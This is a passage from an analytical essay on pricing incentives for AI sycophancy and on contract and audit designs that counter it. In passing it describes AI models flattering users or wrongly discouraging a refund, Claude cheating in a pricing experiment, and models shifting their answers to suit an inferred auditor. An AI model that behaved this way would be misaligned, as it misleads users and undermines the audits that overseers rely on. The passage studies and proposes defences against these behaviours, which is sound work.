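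The shop has less reason to object when the agent misleads a customer in the shop's favour. If the agent wrongly tells her that the law gives her no right to a refund and she gives up, both the shop and the agent's seller may gain. This would be bad advice but not sycophancy, because it is the opposite of what she hoped to hear. Outcome-based pricing rewards any answer that ends a conversation in the approved way, which may be a correct, pleasing or discouraging one.

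These are inferences from the contract terms, which show what the seller is paid for but not how its agents behave. Testing these inferences would require comparing the same agent's answers under different pricing.

### Company efforts against the incentive

Companies also act against any incentive to flatter. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI made such tests part of its launch process. Turley told Rachitsky that OpenAI now measures sycophancy with every release and that GPT-5 scored better than its predecessor. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across the industry since 2024.

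OpenAI also sends some messages to a model other than the one the user chose. In September 2025, after complaints from people who had chosen GPT-4o, Turley said that ChatGPT might switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation became emotional or sensitive. He added that the switching happens separately for each message and that users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

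A reasoning model usually costs more to run, so routing messages to one goes against a company's incentive to save on computation under a flat fee. The routing also overrode some customers' stated preference for the older model. But a company under pressure to cut costs could use the same mechanism to quietly send fewer messages to the slower model, and users who don't ask may not know which model answered them.

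A model can also avoid giving a verdict. Turley said that when someone asks whether to break up with a partner, ChatGPT should help her think the question through and probably not answer it. This prevents a hasty "yes, leave him", but it can also mean that the user doesn't hear an unwelcome answer. A balanced list of questions about the catering plan would be less candid than telling the woman to wait, unless the list made clear how soon her savings would run out.

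By late 2025, OpenAI let users choose among personalities that included "candid" and "friendly", so someone tired of praise could ask for less of it. But the people most likely to choose a comforting adviser may be the ones it would harm most, and a company that offers the choice can satisfy their demand without making its default model more flattering. Whether the "friendly" setting is also more sycophantic depends on how OpenAI trains it. Work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggests that it may be difficult to make a model's tone warmer without also making it more sycophantic.

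## Pricing designs that reward informing the user

Economists and computer scientists have proposed designs that change what earns the seller money, unlike letting users pick a "candid" personality. These designs change what a seller can charge for or what it has to prove before it gets paid. Most of them target overselling, skimping or overcharging, and only a few are relevant to flattery.

The repeat-sale example gives a rough measure of how strong a pricing design's incentive has to be. At the return rates in that example, candid answers become as profitable as pleasing ones once each pleasing answer costs the seller about 17 cents.

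| Design | Distortion it addresses | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mark-ups | Overselling depth | Theory, with weak laboratory support | Buyers can't see costs |
| Independent advice on depth | Overselling depth | Theory and simulations | The adviser may take commission |
| Flat fee with a minimum standard | Padding and skimping | Theory and tests on programming tasks | Renewals still reward pleasing |
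| Pay that ignores ratings and tips | Softening answers to win approval | Indirect, from insurance sales and AI training | Return visits still reward pleasing |
| Refunds for demonstrated error | Agreement with false claims | Little | Users rarely check welcome answers |
| Payment for accuracy | Misstated probabilities | Mathematical proof | Outcomes come late or depend on the advice |
| Payment by tested quality | Secret use of cheaper models | Theory and benchmark data | The test may itself favour flattery |
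| Verifiable billing | Overcharging | A working prototype | It doesn't check the advice |
| Dated public record | Invented or selective track records | Rulings on betting tipsters | Results take too long |
| Independent sycophancy audit | Flattery | Tests of current models | The seller may recognise the auditor |

### Selling depth

Equal mark-ups across depth tiers should remove the reason to sell customers more depth than they need. But student sellers rarely chose equal mark-ups in the laboratory, and Claude cheated even when it chose them. AI companies also keep their costs secret, so customers couldn't confirm that the mark-ups were equal.

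An auction could avoid the need to know costs. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose that users send sample questions to an independent platform, where providers bid a quality and a price. The platform picks the bid worth most to the user after paying the price, and then sets

payment = value of the winner's answers − net value of the second-best bid

The winning provider's payment doesn't depend on the price it bid, so a provider does best by choosing the most efficient amount of computation and bidding its true cost.

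In the auction, the provider that oversold its heavy mode in the earlier example would switch to its light mode, which costs 25 cents to run and is worth $1.40 to the user. Its only rival can offer a net value of 50 cents, so the user would pay 90 cents.

The total gain rises from 80 cents to $1.15, but all of the increase goes to the provider, whose profit rises from 25 cents to 65. The user's share falls from 55 cents to 50. Ending overselling therefore doesn't guarantee that users benefit.

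The auction could also encourage flattery. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that on open-ended tasks, quality could mean average user satisfaction. The platform would then give the work to whichever provider pleased users most for the money.

A simpler way to separate the recommendation from the sale is to have a third party make the recommendation. The woman with the catering plan could pay an independent service a fixed fee to tell her whether her question needs a deep answer. The service would earn the same whatever it recommended, as long as it took no commission from AI companies. Supposedly independent advisers can easily acquire a financial interest in what they recommend, as betting tipsters do when they make deals with bookmakers.

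The independent adviser could itself be an AI system. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates a market in which a language model chooses between two sellers' subscriptions. The model picked the best offer 84% of the time when it had a calculator to work out the costs, compared with 69% when it only received the verified total price. But sellers can adapt their prices and descriptions to how such a buyer chooses, so better choices among existing offers don't necessarily leave consumers better off.

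### Flat fees with a minimum standard

A flat fee removes the reward for padding but tempts the seller to skimp. Health care has the same problem. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models how often professionals have to review an AI system's work. Providers who receive a fixed payment per case earn nothing more for the time an extra review takes, so they push for fewer reviews than would be best for patients.

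Feng and Stiller show how large the effect could be for AI by comparing one attempt at a programming task with eight. They set the fixed price equal to the average of the two metered bills. When the system handled one task at a time, making eight attempts instead of one raised the metered bill about eightfold but at most doubled the cost. With one open model and a cloud provider that took half the revenue, eight attempts were most profitable under metered billing, while one was most profitable under the fixed price.

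Eight attempts produced 19 more correct programs across the 106 tasks and 8 more wrong ones. Ignoring waiting time, the extra attempts were worthwhile if a correct program was worth more than about 10 cents plus 42% of the damage from a wrong one. If a wrong program did $10 of damage, a correct one would have to be worth at least $4.31.

A minimum standard of eight attempts for every request would therefore waste computation on trivial ones. It would be better to require more work only when the stakes are high, such as when someone asks about quitting a job. The standard should also cover what the answer contains, because a seller could meet a minimum token count with padding. For example, it could require every answer about leaving a job to state how long the user's savings will last, which is easy to check.

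Neither kind of rule prevents flattery. A report can state that the savings will last five months and still call the plan brilliant. Under a flat fee, the seller gains if that praise makes the user more likely to renew.

### Ignoring approval and refunding errors

A seller has less reason to soften an answer if its income doesn't depend on ratings or tips. A fixed fee paid in advance, for example, would have relieved the Indian insurance agents of the pressure to go along with clients' mistakes.

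For an AI company, a rule against rewarding approval would have to cover training as well as pay, as OpenAI's 2025 update showed. Cheng and Reshidi argue that even with such a rule, there would still be an incentive to flatter users, because users mainly check the answers that surprise them.

The same habit causes problems for refunds. Refunding customers because they dislike an answer penalises the provider for candour. Refunding them for demonstrated errors is fairer, because they have to show that the answer was wrong, but customers look for errors mainly in answers they dislike. The woman with the catering plan would probably check a warning that her savings will last only five months, and might never check a reassuring estimate of twelve.

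The refund may also be too small. If users can prove one in five of the errors the seller makes to please them, a 50-cent refund costs the seller an average of 10 cents per error, less than the 17 cents it gains. The refund would have to be at least 83 cents, more than the price of the answer. Large refunds could also lead sellers to give vague answers that are hard to prove wrong, such as "your savings should last a while."

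Both problems would be smaller if an independent checker reviewed randomly chosen answers and automatically paid customers for any errors it found. The checker would be as likely to catch an error in a welcome answer as in an unwelcome one, and it could count a missing figure as an error.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating their true probability. A common version pays

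1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a seller believes that a venture has a 30% chance of success, while the client hopes to hear 80%. If the pay is in dollars, an honest forecast of 30% earns 1 − 0.49 = $0.51 if the venture succeeds and 1 − 0.09 = $0.91 if it fails. A forecast of 80% earns $0.96 and $0.36.

| Forecast | Average pay at a true chance of 30% |
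|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × $0.51 + 0.7 × $0.91 = $0.79 |
| 80% | 0.3 × $0.96 + 0.7 × $0.36 = $0.54 |

Pleasing the client costs the seller 25 cents. The average loss, in dollars, is the square of the distance between the forecast and the seller's belief, so a small exaggeration, such as saying 40% instead of 30%, costs only 1 cent.

The exact formula matters. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, points out that a commonly used score, which pays the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is not proper. Under that score, the seller would earn an average of 58 cents for saying 30% and 70 cents for saying 0%, so it would earn more by sounding certain.

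*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that even proper scoring rules differ in how much research they encourage. Suppose the seller would estimate a probability of 50% after a quick look, and either 30% or 70% after deeper research. The deeper research raises its average score from 0.75 to 0.79. If that research costs 98 cents, like the deep answer in the earlier illustration, the seller will do it only if a perfect score pays at least $24.50.

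Repeat sales can outweigh the reward for an accurate forecast. A seller who believes the chance is 30% would earn more by saying 80% if the higher figure made the client's future business worth over 25 cents more. A smaller gain would still reward exaggeration, but less of it. If the gain were the 17 cents from the repeat-sale example and rose steadily with the forecast, the seller would earn the most by saying about 47%. To keep the exaggeration below one percentage point, the client would have to offer about $17 for a perfect score on a question that normally earns the seller 50 cents.

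In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier shows that the mayor can restore honesty with a payment that cancels the forecaster's stake in the decision and adds a proper score. For the catering forecast, the client would deduct about 3 cents for every 10 points of optimism, but she would have to know how much the seller expects to gain from her return visits. If she knew this only roughly, some exaggeration could remain.

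### When the outcome can't settle the payment

The score also can't be calculated until the result is known. If success means that the catering business is still trading in three years, the seller has to wait three years for its money, while the gain from pleasing the owner comes next month. The parties may also disagree about whether the result is a success, for example if the business survives but pays its owner half her old salary. Whoever decides has power over the payment.

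The advice can also determine whether there is a result to score. Suppose the woman starts her business only if the forecast is at least 50%. If the seller honestly says 30%, she keeps her job and the seller earns nothing. If the seller says 80%, she starts the business and the seller earns 54 cents on average. Saying 50% would earn the seller 75 cents. The scoring rule then rewards the seller for encouraging a venture that it expects to fail.

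One remedy is to pay the seller 75 cents whenever the client stays in her job. A forecast of 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens, and if the seller believes the true chance is lower, no forecast that makes her go ahead can earn more on average. The seller gains nothing by encouraging her, but it also has no reason to distinguish a 10% chance from a 40% one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that in such decisions, no proper scoring rule can strictly reward accuracy about the option the client turns down.

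A forecast can also change the chance of success. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forecast with the best expected score then generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Suppose a bank reads the forecast before lending, so that the business's chance of success is 20% plus four-tenths of the forecast. A forecast of 33% would be accurate, because it leads to a 33% chance of success, and it would earn 78 cents on average. A forecast of 0% would earn 80 cents on average, even though it is too pessimistic, because the true chance would be 20%.

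Oesterheld and colleagues found that special scoring rules can bring forecasts as close to accurate as desired when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

When the outcome of advice will never be known, a buyer could compare advisers with one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that honest, informative answers help a reader predict what other informed advisers will say. But if all the advisers know that the woman wants to resign, they may all favor resigning and confirm each other's flattery. It would be safer to tell the comparison models about her finances but not her hopes.

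### Paying for tested quality

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, designed contracts for sellers that might charge for their best model and secretly use a cheaper one. The buyer puts the answer through an automated test and pays according to the result. If the test has only two results, the buyer pays nothing for a fail. For a pass, the lowest payment that makes the better model worth using is

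extra cost of the better model ÷ difference in pass rates

Suppose a deep answer costs the seller 98 cents more than a quick one and passes a test 90% of the time instead of 70%. To make the deep answer as profitable for the seller as the quick one, the buyer has to pay $4.90 per pass. That averages $4.41 per deep answer, which costs $1.00 to produce. If the quick answer passed only 50% of the time, $2.45 per pass would be enough, so the buyer pays more when the test is worse at distinguishing deep answers from quick ones.

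Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen found the same pattern in real benchmark data. They calculated contracts for Meta's older Llama 2 and CodeLlama models. The easier of two programming tests required higher payments than the harder one, because the models' pass rates were closer together on it. When the buyer didn't know the seller's exact costs, payments on both tests rose by about 15%.

For conversation, GPT-4 scored answers to 80 test questions from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for those in between and a bonus for the best. It paid at most $6.63 per million tokens and $5.48 on average. A contract that paid only for top answers cost less on average, at $4.82, but its maximum was $12.20, so the seller took on more risk.

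Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a seller that secretly chooses both the model and the level of effort, and receives a fixed share of the resulting value. The seller switches to the better model only when its share passes a threshold, so raising the share slightly may not change which model it uses.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of testing by starting with a cheap check, such as the answer's length, and paying for a careful one only if the result justifies it. Testing can still cancel out the benefit of a better model. In one of the paper's examples, the better model costs 1 more and produces a result worth 2, but confirming that the seller used it also costs 1, so the buyer gains nothing. For advice, the cheap check also must not depend on whether the answer is welcome,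 because a buyer who inspected only surprising answers would recreate the incentive that Cheng and Reshidi describe.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that payment per success also fails if the client leaves after the first success. The seller then gets one payment whichever model it uses, and may prefer a cheap model that takes more attempts. In data on two older Claude models, the stronger one succeeded 61% of the time and the weaker one 50%, but the stronger one cost 3.4 times as much to run, or about 2.8 times as much per success.

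A contract that pays only if every task succeeds has the opposite weakness. A client who leaves after the first failure never pays, so the seller has no reason to use the better, more expensive model. Velasevic and colleagues instead base payment on the whole record of successes and failures. The seller earns more when the record looks more like the better model's work, and using that model stays worthwhile for the seller no matter when the client leaves.

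Charging for real outcomes doesn't always reward good advice. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes a scheme that pays AI recruiters one fee for each successful candidate screened and another for each successful hire. An adviser paid this way earns nothing by recommending that the company hire nobody. Charging per resolved support case, which *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) treats as a price on the outcome itself, can similarly reward any answer that closes the case.

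These quality contracts are meant to discourage low-effort work, but they could make flattery worse if the test rewards it. A model that grades answers may score agreeable ones higher. A buyer could also test for candour, and pay less when the verdict changes with what the user hopes to hear.

### Proving the bill

Other research has looked at how to verify a token bill. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an independent auditor with access to the seller's model can detect a seller that overstates the number of tokens in a text after about 70 queries.

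*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers longer chains, where a user's software sends requests to a broker, which passes them to an AI company. Suppose a user authorises two requests to an expensive model, one to draft a summary and one to check it. The software might add a third request, or the broker might use a cheaper model or count one genuine receipt twice and leave out the other. Checking each receipt separately wouldn't reveal the duplicate.

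The TokenProv system has the companies on both sides of each handover sign a record of it. An auditor then checks that every request the AI company accepted has exactly one receipt, checks the model and the token count, and recalculates the bill. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds. The version with signed receipts added about 0.06 seconds of processing to each request. Stronger proofs take longer, but the company can delay producing them until someone asks for an audit.

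This would prevent much of the overcharging that hidden reasoning allows, and could show whether a flat-fee seller used the model it promised. It would not reduce flattery, because TokenProv could prove that a model wrote 15,000 tokens of reasoning about the catering plan even if all of that reasoning supported resigning.

### Public records and audits

The UK requires betting tipsters who advertise past winners to register their tips in advance, and AI companies could register their forecasts the same way. A useful record would include every forecast, its date and what the user hoped to hear. If ventures failed more often than the forecasts implied when users had hoped for good news, but not otherwise, the company would appear to be flattering them.

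A large bias would show up quickly, but if ventures with a true 30% chance of success received forecasts of 35%, it would take roughly 340 results to distinguish the bias from bad luck. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model. Many users also wouldn't want their plans published, even without their names.

An audit avoids the wait by testing the current model. The auditor keeps the facts fixed and reverses the user's hopes, much as Naveed and Fain described conflicts from both sides. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answer, so this method suits personal advice.

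The contract has to specify which forms of sycophancy count, because a seller could pass a test for one form and fail a test for another. It also needs a realistic pass mark, since all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user.

To assess praise and tone, an auditor could use the questionnaire from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), developed over four studies for cases with no right answer. Both people and AI models can use it to rate a conversation. Models told to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three of its parts. However, raters liked one part, excitement, and didn't like another, obsequiousness. A seller could therefore improve its score by making its model less obsequious while keeping the excitement that users enjoy.

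Audits can also fail because of who asks the questions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and varied only what the asker said about themselves. Across 30,990 responses, the models' apparent politics shifted with that description. An auditor who sounds like a researcher may also get more careful advice than a worried customer would, so test accounts should look like ordinary customers' accounts.

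A buyer can make part of the payment depend on an audit. If an auditor checked one answer in a thousand and always recognised flattery, the penalty would have to be about $167 to outweigh a gain of 17 cents per answer. In theory, a buyer could keep making inspections rarer and the amount at stake larger, but Saig, Garbuz and colleagues consider this unrealistic. One of their remedies is a rule that an inspection can lower the normal payment but never raise it.

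Subscriptions make this easier because one model serves many people. In the earlier renewal example, a monthly penalty of $6 per subscriber would cancel the gain from pleasing answers. If the whole $20 fee depended on a monthly audit, the audit would have to catch flattery at least 30% of the time to have the same effect. An individual can't negotiate such terms, but an employer buying thousands of seats might be able to, and a regulator could require them.

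### Combinations for three kinds of question

Payment for a forecast can depend on its accuracy if the event is close and clearly defined. The woman and the seller might agree to use her bank statements to check a forecast of whether her sales will exceed $5,000 in the third month. The seller would register its forecast with an independent body and receive a small fixed fee plus a payment based on a squared-error score. The amount at stake would have to be large compared with what the seller earns from repeat business, and the seller should also receive a payment if she decides not to start. These arrangements would cost too much for a single question from a private user, but a bank that assesses hundreds of small businesses could afford them.

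A factual question, such as how much tax a user would owe on her first year's profit, has an answer that someone can check now. A fixed price would suit it, with the same mark-up at every depth if the seller offers several. An independent checker would test random answers, including some given to users who had asserted something false, and each error would cost the seller more than the price of the answer. If the seller charges by the token, the buyer could also require verifiable billing. Since a checker can recognise a failed answer, the seller can start with a quick answer and go deeper only if it fails.

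Personal advice that no later outcome can prove right or wrong needs the most indirect approach. A flat fee with no commission, and no reward for approval in either pay or training, would remove the most direct incentives to please. Sellers would still have an incentive to please users so that they renew. Audits that repeat a question with the user's hopes reversed, to see whether the advice changes, would counter that incentive if enough of the fee depended on the results. The audits should also require a definite recommendation, or a seller could pass by giving everyone the same list of pros and cons.

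The seller can also separate the parts of the woman's question that have answers. How long her savings will last can be calculated, and her sales in the third month can be forecast. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much she dislikes her job and how badly a failure would hurt her, so two candid advisers could disagree. On that part, an audit can check only that the advice doesn't change with what she hopes to hear.
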